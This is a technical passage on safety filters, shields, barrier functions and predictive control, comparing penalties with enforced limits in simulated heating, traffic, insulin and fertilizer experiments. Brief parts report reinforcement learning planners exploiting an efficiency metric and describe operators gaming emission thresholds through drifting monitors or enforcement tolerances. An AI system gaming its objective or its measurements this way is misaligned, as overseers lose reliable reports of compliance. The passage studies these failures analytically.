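Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds the largest safe set. For each state, it considers the best sequence of actions and records the smallest distance to a violation along the way. If that distance is negative, a violation is unavoidable and the state is outside the set. Wang and colleagues computed this for a small simulated car on a race track. The safe part of the track shrank as the car's speed rose, because a faster car needs more room to stop or turn. The computation covers a grid of states, so it suits systems with few variables. With ten grid points per variable, five variables need 100,000 points and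 ten variables need 10 billion.

### Shields built from formal rules

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, construct a filter automatically from a written rule. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step".
2. The developer adds a coarse model of how the surroundings can respond to each action.
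3. An algorithm treats the two as a game between the system and its surroundings, and finds every state from which the system can keep to the rule whatever the surroundings do.
4. While the optimizer runs, the shield blocks any action that could lead out of those states.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second. Up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. A shield blocks the controller from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds with the valve open could add 6 litres if none flows out. The shield also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because three seconds with it closed could drain 3.

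The shield needs only the flow rates and the valve rule, while the learner works out by trial and error how much energy the heater uses at each level. Under this coarse model, the shield blocks only actions that could eventually lead to a breach. A shield can mask unsafe actions before the policy chooses, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards. In the second arrangement, the policy can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. Even the tank produced a game with 602 states, and the number of states grows exponentially as rules and models become more detailed.

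### Control barrier functions

For systems that move continuously, such as cars, developers often use a control barrier function. This is a number *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows an action *u* in state *x* only if

ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*))

Here ḣ is the rate at which *h* would change under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The margin *h* may shrink, but the maximum permitted rate falls to zero as *h* approaches zero. If α(*h*) = γ*h* for a constant γ, the margin after *t* seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−γ*t*), which never reaches zero.

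In the braking example, *h* can be the distance to the sign minus the distance the car needs for braking:

*h* = *d* − (*v*² − 8.3²) / 4

Working out ḣ turns the inequality into a limit on the acceleration *a*:

*a* ≤ 2(γ*h*/*v* − 1)

If γ is 0.5 per second, a car doing 50 km/h must start braking 59 metres before the sign. If it uses up all its spare distance, *h* is zero and the formula requires braking at 2 m/s², the most the brakes can deliver. If γ is 1, the filter doesn't intervene until 45 metres before the sign, but the car must then brake harder.

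The filter usually chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed, which is a form of projection. For many vehicles, this is a small optimization problem that a computer can solve in real time. This kind of filter makes smooth corrections, whereas one that takes over only at the edge of the safe set can make the vehicle jerk as control switches between two controllers.

Finding *h* is the difficult part. Using only the distance to the sign would be simpler, but the brakes affect the car's position only through its speed, so at any given instant braking doesn't change how fast that distance is shrinking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a simple barrier constraint can't be enforced in such cases. The function has to include the speed, or the developer has to use a more elaborate kind of barrier. According to Wang and colleagues, there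 is no universal formula for *h*, and different valid functions give safe sets of different sizes, often smaller than the largest possible one. When the set is smaller, the filter blocks some actions that would have been safe.

Barrier functions can also combine a hard limit with a soft goal. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) applies them to adaptive cruise control, which tries to hold a chosen speed while staying a safe distance behind the car in front. When the car in front is slower than the chosen speed, the system can't do both. The paper's controller treats the safe distance as a hard constraint and slows the car as much as necessary to keep it.

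### Predictive control with hard constraints

Predictive control works with whole plans instead of single actions. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict where each candidate plan would lead over the next few seconds. It rejects any plan predicted to break a limit at any point, chooses the best of the rest, carries out only that plan's first action, and then plans again. The controller can be the optimizer itself, or it can filter a policy's actions by choosing the remaining plan whose first action is closest to what the policy proposed.

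A controller that predicts only a short way ahead can detect a limit too late to obey it. At 50 km/h, a two-second prediction covers 28 metres, but the car needs 31 metres to brake for the sign. Developers solve this by also requiring each plan to end in a safe set. If the controller later finds no acceptable plan, it can follow the rest of the previous one, which is known to end safely.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points out that a controller can directly enforce any traffic rule that developers can write as an inequality, such as a minimum following distance. For rules that may sometimes give way, developers can instead penalize plans that break them. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) describes a controller that covers 25 ranked traffic rules and uses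 slack variables, which let a plan exceed a limit but penalize it for doing so. A limit with slack is a penalty, even if the software lists it as a constraint, so an inspector needs to check for slack before calling a predictive controller's limits hard.

### What the guarantee assumes

All of these methods can fail if the system starts outside the safe set, or if any of five assumptions is false. In the braking example, the assumptions are:

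- The model is correct. If the tyres allow braking at only 1.5 m/s², a car that starts braking 31 metres before the sign passes it at 36 km/h.
- The measurements are correct. If the speedometer reads 2 km/h too low, the car passes the sign at 32 km/h while showing 30.
- Disturbances stay within known bounds. A 5% downhill slope takes about 0.5 m/s² off the braking, with the same result as the poor tyres. A filter designed for such slopes would start braking 41 metres before the sign.
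- The actuators work. A filter can order the car to brake, but it can't make worn brakes respond.
- A permitted action exists. If the sign comes into view only 20 metres away, no action lets a car doing 50 km/h comply.

The last assumption can fail even when every component works. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that safety limits and the limits of the actuators can conflict and leave a barrier filter with no solution. For some simple systems, they provide tests that a developer can run in advance to find out where this could happen. (What an optimizer should do when it has no permitted action is a separate problem.)

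Krasowski and colleagues require the model to cover everything the real system might do, but it doesn't have to be exact. A developer who is unsure about the brakes can therefore assume the worst plausible ones, though the filter will then block more actions that would have been safe. If the assumptions are too cautious, the filter allows only trivial actions. Their example is a car that stands at the roadside forever.

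*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a system stays within a somewhat enlarged version of its safe set when disturbances are larger than the design allowed for. A developer who can estimate the enlargement can allow for it by giving the filter a stricter limit than the law requires. A filter that checks the car only every half second also needs a margin for the delay, because at 50 km/h the car can travel another 7 metres before the brakes come on.

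A mathematical proof guarantees safety only if the model is correct. In the game used to build Alshiekh and colleagues' shields, the system wins whenever its surroundings behave in a way that contradicts the model. If 3 litres a second flowed into the tank instead of the modelled 2, the tank could overflow even though the proof was valid.

### Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

Some limits apply to the action itself, such as a cap on the kilograms of nitrogen spread. To enforce that cap, a filter mostly needs a running total. Other limits apply to an outcome, such as the level in a tank or the amount of nitrate that reaches the groundwater. To enforce these, the filter has to predict what each action will cause.

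Nitrate is particularly hard to predict. Suppose 300 mm of rain drains through a field over the winter. That is 3 million litres per hectare, which at 50 mg per litre would carry 150 kg of nitrate, containing about 34 kg of nitrogen. If 15% to 30% of the nitrogen the farmer spreads ends up in this water, depending on the weather and the crop, the highest rate that keeps the water below 50 mg per litre is between 113 and 226 kg per hectare. A filter that has to prevent every breach must cap the rate at 113 kg. If it caps the rate at 170 kg, the water will exceed the limit in some years, and nobody may find out until it reaches a monitoring well.

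The Nitrates Directive's manure limit avoids this problem by capping the kilograms of nitrogen applied, which leaves the prediction to the legislators. Software can enforce this limit much more easily, but the optimizer can comply while the groundwater still exceeds 50 mg of nitrate per litre. Speed and sulphur dioxide concentrations are also outcomes, since speed depends on the pedals and sulphur dioxide depends on the fuel and gas cleaning. However, instruments measure both almost immediately, so the filter has to predict only a short way ahead and can correct its errors quickly.

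### What a policy learns behind a filter

A filter can prevent a policy from learning to stay within the limit by itself. Suppose projection reduces every proposal above 50 kg per hectare to 50, and training gives the original proposal the reward for 50. Proposals of 51, 60 and 500 kg then all receive the same reward, so the policy can't learn from training that 500 is worse than 51, or that either is unlawful. The policy might learn to propose 60, which is harmless only as long as the filter works.

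Alshiekh and colleagues accept that their shield must stay on after training, because it replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and the policy never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions. A mask has a similar effect, because the policy never tries the forbidden actions and so learns nothing about them. Tests with the filter on will show no violations, however much the policy depends on it. The intervention rate, the share of steps in which the filter changes the action, is a better indication of that dependence.

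A developer could instead train the policy without a filter and add one at deployment. Training then exposes the policy to the consequences of its violations, at least in a simulator. But once the filter changes the policy's actions, the policy may end up in situations that did not occur in training, such as approaching a junction much more slowly than before.

The usual fix is to keep the filter on during training and penalize the policy whenever the filter intervenes. If the penalty is €1 per kilogram of correction, a proposal of 60 kg loses €10 and a proposal of 51 kg loses €1, so training pushes the policy towards 50 kg. In Krasowski and colleagues' experiments, this combination earned more reward and needed fewer interventions than a filter alone. The final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the filter has to stay on after training.

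With a working filter, the penalty weight also matters much less, because setting it too low only makes the filter intervene more often.

### Checking a car's plans against traffic law

*Legal Decision-making for Highway Automated Driving* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that checks and corrects a car's planned trajectory on Chinese highways. It covers the rules on speed limits, following distance, lane changes and overtaking. The system runs after the car's ordinary planner, which it leaves unchanged. A monitor predicts whether the planned trajectory would break a rule and assigns any violation to one of seven basic types. Each type has a prepared correction, such as a lower target speed or an order to stay in lane. A predictive controller then follows the corrected trajectory, with the legal speed and lane position as hard constraints.

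For example, a car travelling above 100 km/h must stay at least 100 metres behind the vehicle ahead, or 50 metres at lower speeds. If the gap is too small, the system slows the car and prevents it from changing lanes. In one test, the system used a target of 105 metres instead of 100 so that the car would not repeatedly cross the limit.

Ma and colleagues tested the system in simulation, using overhead recordings of real traffic and giving it control of each left-lane vehicle in turn. Compliance rose from 13.85% to 84.46%, and active violations fell to zero. The remaining violations included passive ones, which other vehicles cause.

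The first figure makes the improvement look larger than it would probably be for an automated car. It describes recorded drivers in congested traffic, and Ma and colleagues had doubled all speeds and distances to make the recordings more suitable. The remaining violations are more informative because they show when the guarantee doesn't apply. Many vehicles were already in violation when they first appeared in the recording, so they started outside any safe set. Others kept a lawful distance until a neighbouring driver behaved unreasonably. On a busy road, another driver can pull in 40 metres ahead, and no filter can prevent that. According to Krasowski and colleagues, developers often weaken the requirement for this reason and don't count violations that other road users make unavoidable.

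Later work has made such corrections faster and extended them to more rules. In *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2024) save computing time by repairing a trajectory that breaks traffic rules instead of planning a new one. They tested their method in simulators and on a real vehicle.

A traffic-law filter also needs to know which rules apply at each place. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, trained a language model to match 310 provisions of Chinese traffic rules to the driving situations they cover. The model found 95% of the correct matches, but about a quarter of the matches it made were wrong. A filter that relied on it would miss some rules and block some lawful actions.

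The newest test, *TrafficSignBench* (2026), covers 34 traffic signs. Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues placed the signs on real street maps of Moscow and designed each simulated drive so that the sign would matter, for instance by making a forbidden road the shortest route. Many other compliance measures also count the time when a rule doesn't apply, which makes planners look more compliant with rules that are rarely relevant. In this test, a planner had to obey the sign and reach its destination, so it couldn't score by standing still. Standard planners did both in only 2.9% to 9.0% of cases, partly because they had no explicit information about the rules.

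Smirnova and colleagues then added enforced limits to the existing planners, such as hard braking before a stop line, without changing the underlying models. They ran eight of these filtered planners on 23,200 training drives and kept up to two of the best successful runs from each. They used these runs to retrain one learned planner, PlanT-2, and gave it the signs as an input. Its score rose from 5.9% to 72.3%.

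The retrained planner in this experiment learned from examples that the filter had already corrected, which addresses the worry that filtering hides what lawful behaviour looks like. But it still disobeyed the sign or failed to arrive in more than a quarter of the test drives, so a developer who needs compliance every time would have to keep a filter on the finished planner too.

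## Experiments that compare penalties with enforced limits

Most of the experiments described so far changed several things at once, such as the learning method, the information available to the policy and the form of the limit. A fairer comparison gives two optimizers the same task, world model and training, and changes only how they treat the requirement. Chen and colleagues made this comparison for building heating in November 2026, first with optimizers that plan and then with optimizers that learn.

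### Heating buildings by planning

The task comes from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a 2026 competition in which a single controller must run the heating, ventilation and cooling of unfamiliar buildings. Every five minutes it sets air temperatures, dampers and valves. Its score, where lower is better, is a weighted sum of discomfort (0.6), energy cost (0.2) and carbon emissions (0.2). Discomfort measures how much productivity the occupants lose when a room is outside its comfort band. Chen and colleagues treated the comfort band as the requirement, and energy and carbon as quantities to minimize.

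The planner predicts each room's next temperature and looks for the cheapest settings. One version searches only among settings that it predicts will keep every room within its temperature band. If there are none, as can happen while a cold building warms up, it minimizes the deviation first and the cost second. The other version can let rooms leave the band, but incurs a penalty for each degree of deviation. Both versions use the same model and search.

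The table gives their scores, multiplied by 1,000. The training scenarios combine six buildings with five climates. The penalty weights are in watts per degree.

| Treatment of the comfort band | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 100,000 | 8.50 | 11.06 |
| Penalty weight 10,000 | 8.48 | 11.49 |
| Penalty weight 3,000 | 9.14 | 52.97 |
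| Penalty weight 1,000 | 142.2 | 630.9 |

The heaviest penalty matched the enforced limit on both sets of buildings, as shadow price theory predicts. At a weight of 3,000, the planner used 3% less energy and carbon in the training scenarios but caused about six times as much discomfort.

The weight of 10,000 had the best score on the training scenarios, 0.2% better than the enforced limit, but it scored 3.9% worse than the limit on the unseen buildings. It nearly doubled discomfort there and reduced energy and carbon by less than 1%. Most buildings' scores hardly changed, but six of the 48 were more than 1% worse, and the score with Phoenix's weather was 11.6% worse. The shadow price of comfort varies with the building and the climate, just as the shadow price of nitrogen varied with the price of wheat.

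This result reflects a problem with tuning more than with penalties in general. A developer who tunes for the best score tends to pick a weight just large enough for the training buildings, which leaves no margin for a building where comfort is harder to maintain. Choosing 100,000 instead would have worsened the training score by 0.2% and avoided the problem. The loss also depends on which buildings are used for testing. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the 10,000 weight and the enforced limit scored practically the same, at 0.01184 and 0.01185.

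Chen and colleagues also looked for conditions in which a penalty is better. They estimated the shadow price at about 0.15 by comparing the weights of 10,000 and 3,000 on the training scenarios. The competition's weight of 0.6 is four times that estimate, so staying within the band was worthwhile.

The planners never use the competition's score, so Chen and colleagues could rescore the same runs with a lower weight on comfort. With a weight of 0.2, the enforced limit still did as well as the best penalty. At 0.06, the penalty of 3,000 did 1.8% better than the limit. It took a weight of 0.006, a hundredth of the one used in the competition, for the penalty of 1,000 to do 28% better. That last case resembles the wheat farmer's voluntary target of 150 kg, which was worth less to the farmer than it cost to meet. It is weak evidence about a limit that the optimizer must obey however much performance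 it loses.

### Heating buildings by learning

For the second comparison, Chen and colleagues trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy set the airflow and heat for each room, and the planner's search chose the other settings. They tried three treatments:

- A fixed penalty used the competition's own weight for discomfort.
- A multiplier started at the same weight and rose while discomfort in training exceeded a target.
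- A projection layer replaced each action with the nearest one that the room model predicted would keep the room within its band.

All three learners received the same information from the room model, so the projected policy had no extra information. The table gives the total score on four held-out combinations of building and climate, with the part due to discomfort in brackets. Both numbers are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better. Scores in the first two columns are averages over three training runs, and those in the last two are averages over two.

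| Treatment | 50,000 steps | 400,000 steps | 1.2 million steps | 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 61.4 (0.14) | 43.7 (0.10) | 40.0 (0.12) | 57.2 (0.13) |
| Fixed penalty | 92.3 (21.9) | 49.9 (5.7) | 48.7 (10.1) | 47.1 (21.2) |
| Multiplier | 93.2 (21.3) | 46.6 (2.2) | 37.8 (0.6) | 28.0 (1.6) |

At the first test, the projected policy caused about 1/150 as much discomfort as the other two. It did not have to learn the comfort band, so its training could go towards saving energy. By 400,000 steps, the three treatments' total scores overlapped across runs, and only discomfort clearly separated them. The multiplier then overtook projection, and its two runs finished at 21 and 35.

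For a legal limit, the figures in brackets matter more than the totals. At the end of training, the multiplier method had the best score but caused about 12 times as much discomfort as projection. The multiplier kept rising throughout training, to 61 in one run and 50 in the other, because discomfort fell below the target only when the simulated building was almost empty. In the held-out tests, discomfort increased between 1.2 and 3 million steps, although it was still falling in training.

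The projected policy began to get worse after about 1.3 million steps, using more energy and emitting more carbon with no change in discomfort. This happened in both runs, and in the training buildings as well as the held-out ones, so poor generalization doesn't explain it. Chen and colleagues also ruled out random exploration and the restart of training at 1.2 million steps. They did not find the cause, but they suggest it may be that the learning algorithm credits the action the policy proposed, while the building receives the corrected action. The manure planner had a similar problem with its filter. The usual remedy is a penalty on corrections, which this projection layer did not include. A developer could also keep the policy saved before the decline.

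The policy trained with the fixed penalty never learned to stay within the comfort band. In theory the weight was high enough, because it was four times the shadow price and the best policy under it would have met the requirement. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the learning signal was too weak. All the rooms share one reward at each step, which dilutes the effect of a violation in any one room. The multiplier amplified that effect by growing to 19 to 30 times its starting value within 400,000 steps.

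Chen and colleagues used only the competition's penalty weight, so their results don't show whether the policy needed a multiplier or just a heavier fixed penalty. A further test would be a fixed penalty 20 or 30 times as heavy.

The choice between planning and learning made more difference than the treatment of the limit. On the competition's hidden buildings, where lower scores are better, the policies trained for 1.2 million steps scored 0.0585 with the fixed penalty, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0354 with the multiplier. The planner with an enforced limit scored 0.0119, about a third of the best learned result. These are single scores for single policies, but the gap is large. A developer who has a usable model of the building may not need to train a policy.

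### An override compared with a multiplier

Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act*, compared an action filter with a multiplier on three simulated machines that fall over unless repeatedly corrected: a pendulum, a pole on a cart, and a drone that moves in two dimensions. The policy chooses each correction and how long to wait before the next one. Each control update requires sensing, computing and communication, so the paper measures efficiency by the mean time between updates. Longer waits are more efficient but give the machine more time to tip over.

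Before each action, a simple model predicts the machine's tilt at the next update. If the predicted tilt exceeds a limit (8.6 degrees for the pendulum), the filter hands control to a conventional controller, and the next update follows after the shortest possible interval. The version with a multiplier makes the same prediction but only penalizes the policy, which can still take the action.

Haroon and colleagues trained each version three times and tested each resulting policy in 100 runs. The table compares the best checkpoints, saved when the average reward per step peaked. The last column gives the multiplier version's violations at the end of training.

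| Machine | Time between updates, override | Time between updates, multiplier | Steps over the limit, multiplier | Steps over the limit, multiplier, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.304 s | 7.95% | 43.5% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.149 s | 0% | 0.3% |
| Drone | 0.281 s | 0.188 s | 35.4% | 59.4% |

Haroon and colleagues say the override allows zero violations by construction, because it replaces any action that would lead to one. Their proof shows only that the backup controller reduces a combined measure of the machine's position and speed in a simplified linear model. They acknowledge that the tilt alone can still grow for a while as that measure falls. Achieving zero violations therefore also depends on how accurately they are predicted and how early the override acts.

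The multiplier's results varied widely. On the pendulum, the violation rate at the end of training had a standard deviation of 49 percentage points across the three training runs, which was larger than the average rate. The low rate for the pole on a cart is misleading because an episode ends as soon as the pole tilts past the 12-degree limit, so each episode can contain at most one violating step. Many of the final policy's episodes did end early, so a count of failed episodes would have been more informative than a count of violating steps.

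The enforced limit also made the policies more efficient. When Haroon and colleagues removed the override and its associated penalty, the time between updates at the best checkpoint fell by 31% for the pendulum, 46% for the pole and 21% for the drone. They explain that the override lets a policy commit to long intervals during training, because the backup controller takes over if an interval would be too long. With only a penalty, the policy has to choose its intervals more cautiously.

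The version with the override also lost 100 points of reward each time the filter intervened, so the experiment compares a penalty with a filter plus a penalty. That combination worked well in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments. At this version's best checkpoints, the override acted on less than 2% of steps.

The results also depended on the learning algorithm. Those in the table come from DQN, which chooses from a fixed list of actions. On a more realistic drone with 12 state variables, Haroon and colleagues used SAC, which handles continuous actions and encourages random exploration. There the multiplier had no violations, and its mean time between updates was slightly longer than the override's, at about 0.31 seconds against 0.30. The researchers think SAC's exploration kept the policy away from the limit. With PPO, even the override did badly, and the best time on the pendulum was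 only about 0.09 seconds. The multiplier's high violation rates with DQN therefore may not carry over to other algorithms.

The filter was more dependable than the penalty when the machine differed from its model. With the cart and pole 30% lighter than the model assumed, the filter kept the system stable but made it less efficient. It intervened on 14% of steps, and the time between updates fell by 37%. In the building experiment, switching to a different building left the tuned penalty too low and increased discomfort.

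### A hard allowance and a soft charge

Comfort bands and tilt limits apply at every moment, whereas a nitrogen cap is an allowance that runs down over the year. Mguni, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints*, tested an allowance in a simulator of type 1 diabetes. Their policy gives fast-acting or long-acting insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose between 70 and 180 mg per decilitre. It can intervene up to 40 times a day, and at most 12 of those interventions can be fast-acting.

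In the hard version, the policy receives the remaining allowance as an input, and a mask blocks any intervention that would exceed it. In the soft version, the reward includes a small penalty for every intervention, and the policy has no mask or information about the remaining allowance.

The hard version used exactly 40 interventions and kept glucose in range 91.0% of the time, while the soft version used 82.6 on average and kept it in range 96.7% of the time. About 30 of the soft version's interventions were fast-acting, so it exceeded that part of the allowance as well. Glucose never fell below the range in either version. The soft version's 43 extra interventions gave the patient about 81 more minutes in range each day.

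Mguni and colleagues conclude that a soft penalty can't guarantee that a policy stays within an allowance, whatever the penalty's weight. That may be true, but their experiment is a poor test of what penalties can do. They tried only one weight, and the penalty started with the first intervention rather than the 41st, so the soft version's reward didn't include the limit of 40. The policy also couldn't observe the remaining allowance, which it would need in order to ration its interventions. A heavy penalty on interventions beyond 40, with the running total in the state, might have kept the policy within the limit. The comparison also covers only one training run per version and a single virtual patient, and Mguni and colleagues describe it as purely descriptive.

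The soft version may be the better controller if the allowance is only a matter of convenience, since the patient spends more time in range. The hard version is preferable only if the limit of 40 is binding.

Mguni and colleagues also tested an enforced limit combined with a learned penalty. In a simulated warehouse, a policy could order stock at most 60 times over 100 periods. Trained with PPO under this enforced limit alone, it met 98.6% of demand. They then kept the limit and added a penalty multiplier that rose when the policy proposed too many orders. The share of demand met fell to an average of 61.5% over five training runs, with wide variation between runs.

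The allowance was already secure, so the multiplier could do little except discourage orders, including useful ones. Penalizing only corrections would have been more precise.

### Learned constraints for nitrogen

A research group at Wageningen University in the Netherlands ran the nitrogen experiments, training fertilizer planners in a simulator called CropGym. In *Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning*, Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues (2025) argue for learned constraints over hard-coded ones. They say hard-coding can reduce exploration and keep the learner from finding out why some actions are poor choices.

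Baja and colleagues' planner decides each week whether to fertilize a field of winter wheat, and can apply up to 80 kg per hectare at a time. A detailed crop model simulates the wheat's growth and the movement of nitrogen through the soil. The researchers trained the planner ten times with randomly generated weather and tested it on 39 years of real weather from Lelystad.

The goal combines yield with two measures of nitrogen use. Nitrogen use efficiency is the nitrogen in the harvested grain divided by the nitrogen that enters the field through fertilizer, seed and deposition from the air. Its target is 0.5 to 0.9. A lower figure means nitrogen is being wasted, while a higher one suggests the crop is depleting the soil. Nitrogen surplus is the nitrogen that enters the field minus the nitrogen in the grain, and its target is 0 to 40 kg per hectare. The planner receives extra reward for yield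 only when it meets both targets.

Multipliers enforce two further constraints. The planner may fertilize at most four times a season, and only between the crop's emergence and flowering. In early experiments without these constraints, planners exploited the efficiency measure. They held back nitrogen to make the efficiency figure look better, then fertilized just before harvest, which Baja and colleagues call unrealistic and potentially harmful.

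For comparison, the researchers trained three planners, each with a reward from earlier research: yield, profit, or yield minus nitrogen losses. These planners had the same two constraints, plus multipliers intended to keep efficiency and surplus within the target ranges. The table gives median results per hectare, and its last row shows a fixed schedule based on standard practice.

| Planner | Nitrogen applied | Surplus | Efficiency | Yield |
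|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency reward | 190 kg | 27 kg | 0.87 | 9.4 t |
| Yield reward | 210 kg | 50 kg | 0.79 | 9.6 t |
| Profit reward | 290 kg | 120 kg | 0.61 | 9.9 t |
| Yield minus losses | 140 kg | −11 kg | 1.07 | 9.1 t |
| Standard practice | 220 kg | 53 kg | 0.78 | 9.6 t |

Only the planner with the efficiency reward had a median surplus within the target. It used 30 kg less nitrogen than standard practice and had a slightly lower yield. But its efficiency was above 0.9 in ten of the years, a sign of soil depletion, whereas standard practice stayed within the efficiency range every year.

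Of these experiments, the profit planner comes closest to testing a nitrogen limit with a multiplier, and it failed badly, with a median surplus three times the maximum. Baja and colleagues found that the network that predicts violations couldn't predict efficiency or surplus accurately, even with full access to the nitrogen data. Both figures are final only at harvest, long after the decisions that determine them. The printed formulas for these two constraints also give a cost of 1 when the planner is inside the target range, which would penalize compliance. This is probably a misprint, but if the software did the same, the multipliers were pushing the planner out of the target range.

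The constraints on timing and the number of applications worked better. Baja and colleagues illustrate this with the 2020 season, in which the planners with the efficiency and yield rewards both obeyed these constraints. But the researchers didn't compare the planners with a hard-coded version, so the experiment doesn't test the paper's argument against hard-coding. A mask enforcing the constraints would have been easy to build, since it needs only the number of applications so far and the crop's growth stage, both of which the planner already observes.

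Haroon and colleagues' experiments suggest that the worry about exploration doesn't always hold, since removing the override made the learned policies less efficient. Learning why an action is bad also matters less for a legal cap than for good farming practice. A planner can stay within a cap of 8,500 kg without learning the reasons for it, as long as something outside the policy enforces the cap.

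The planner generalized poorly to other soils. Baja and colleagues had trained it on one medium-textured soil, and it applied a median of 190 kg on coarse and fine soils too. On coarse, sandy soil, which drains quickly, the surplus rose to 55 kg and the yield fell to 7.7 tonnes. Standard practice yielded 8.5 tonnes there but left a larger surplus of 78 kg. On fine clay the median surplus was 25 kg, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 12 to 67 kg.

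The planner also did badly in 2020, when extreme rain on the day the crop flowered kept it from taking up nitrogen. The planner had already applied 190 kg by then. The fixed schedule also did badly that year, so the problem was not specific to learned constraints. A planner would have needed a forecast to avoid it. A cap on the nitrogen applied would have been no harder to obey that year, but meeting a limit on the surplus depends on the weather after the last application.

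### A nitrogen cap based on Dutch rules

Unlike that experiment, another CropGym study includes a legal cap on the amount of nitrogen. *To Measure or Not* (Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis, 2025) limits its planner to 200 kg of nitrogen per hectare in a season because Dutch regulations restrict fertilizer use. The study's main question was how often a planner should pay to measure the crop and soil, so the cap was just part of the setting.

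In every scenario, the planner learned to apply the full 200 kg of nitrogen, so the cap was binding and its shadow price was presumably above zero. But yields still differed, because planners with less information timed their applications worse. The median yield was 7.9 tonnes per hectare when measurements were free, 7.5 at realistic prices, and 6.6 when measurements were so expensive that the planner almost never made them. The lower yields mean that more of the nitrogen was wasted, which a cap on the total amount doesn't prevent.

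The study didn't test a penalty in place of the cap, so it can't show whether a penalty would also have kept the planner to 200 kg. None of the experiments in this section tests a legal nitrogen cap or emission limit both as a penalty and as an enforced limit.

CropGym already has most of what such a test would need. One planner could have a mask that blocks any application above the remaining allowance. Others could have a multiplier or a fixed penalty on each kilogram over 200, at several weights above and below the shadow price. All of them should receive the remaining allowance as an input, which the soft version of the insulin controller did not. Researchers could then change the soil and the price of wheat without retraining, and report how often each planner exceeded the cap and by how much. The building experiment suggests that a penalty weight just above the shadow price would be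 the first to fail.

### From the simulator to the field

All these experiments took place in simulators, which matters more for some limits than for others. A fertilizer cap is measured in kilograms, which are the same in a simulator as on a farm, so a mask that keeps a simulated planner to 200 kg should do the same on a real field if the records of what the farmer has applied are correct. The planner will stay within the cap even if the predicted yield is wrong.

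A learned penalty gives no such protection, because training fits the planner to the simulator's soils, weather and prices. Moving between two simulated soils was enough to cause the drop in performance on sandy soil. Real farms also have pests and diseases, which the crop model leaves out. The planner with the efficiency reward used weekly figures for soil nitrate, crop uptake and nitrogen losses, and Baja and colleagues accept that a farmer couldn't realistically measure all of these every week.

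Limits on outcomes are harder to transfer, whether they are enforced or learned through penalties. Chen and colleagues enforced a limit on a room's predicted temperature, and some discomfort remained even in simulation. Discomfort was more than three times as high in the unseen buildings as in the training scenarios. Some of it occurred when no setting could meet the requirement, and some may have come from errors in the model. Both problems would probably be worse in a real building.

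Simulations are better at exposing failures than at ruling them out. The tuned heating penalty and the multiplier on the drone both failed under conditions much simpler than real ones, so there is good reason to distrust the same set-ups in practice. But a policy that completes 100 independent test runs without a violation could still have a true violation rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For a planner with an annual nitrogen cap, that rate would mean exceeding the cap about once every 33 years.

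## How optimizers behave close to a threshold

The experiments so far counted how often an optimizer broke a limit. What happens just inside the limit matters too, because an optimizer that gains from every extra unit will usually go as far as the rule allows. It may also find ways to go further that no inspector records as a breach. Four behaviours are easy to confuse:

- Operating lawfully at the limit. A coal plant with a limit of 150 mg of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre cleans its gas just enough to average 150.
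- Moving harm to a place or time where nobody measures it. The plant cleans its gas less when the wind carries the smoke away from the nearest air monitor.
- Distorting the measurement. The operator lets the stack monitor drift until it reads low.
- Steering by the enforcement tolerance instead of the limit. The European allowance for measurement error is worth up to 30 mg at this limit, so a controller that aims for readings of 180 mg passes the check, even if the monitor is accurate and the plant really emits 180.

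In the compliance records, all four can look the same: a long row of results just inside the threshold.

Most of the evidence comes from companies and vehicle inspectors, not from software. It shows which incentives a threshold creates for anyone who profits from exceeding it. A learned controller with the same incentives could find the strategies these people and companies use, but this evidence can't show that it would.

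### Jumps and slopes

Behavior near a threshold depends on the shape of the sanction. A fixed fine makes the cost jump at the threshold, while a per-unit penalty only changes the cost's slope. Economists call the jump a notch and the change of slope a kink.

Suppose many farms grow wheat under the 180 kg nitrogen cap, and their fields differ only in how much nitrogen would be most profitable without it. By ignoring the cap, a farm whose best rate is *N* gains

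0.016 × (*N* − 180)² euros per hectare

An expected fine of €10 a hectare deters the farm from exceeding the 180 kg limit if it would gain less than €10 a hectare by doing so, which is true for best rates up to 205 kg. A penalty of €0.80 per excess kilogram instead lowers the farm's preferred rate by 25 kg, but never below 180 kg.

| Best rate without a cap | With a fixed fine of €10 | With €0.80 per excess kg |
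|---|---|---|
| 170 kg | 170 kg | 170 kg |
| 190 kg | 180 kg | 180 kg |
| 200 kg | 180 kg | 180 kg |
| 210 kg | 210 kg | 185 kg |
| 220 kg | 220 kg | 195 kg |

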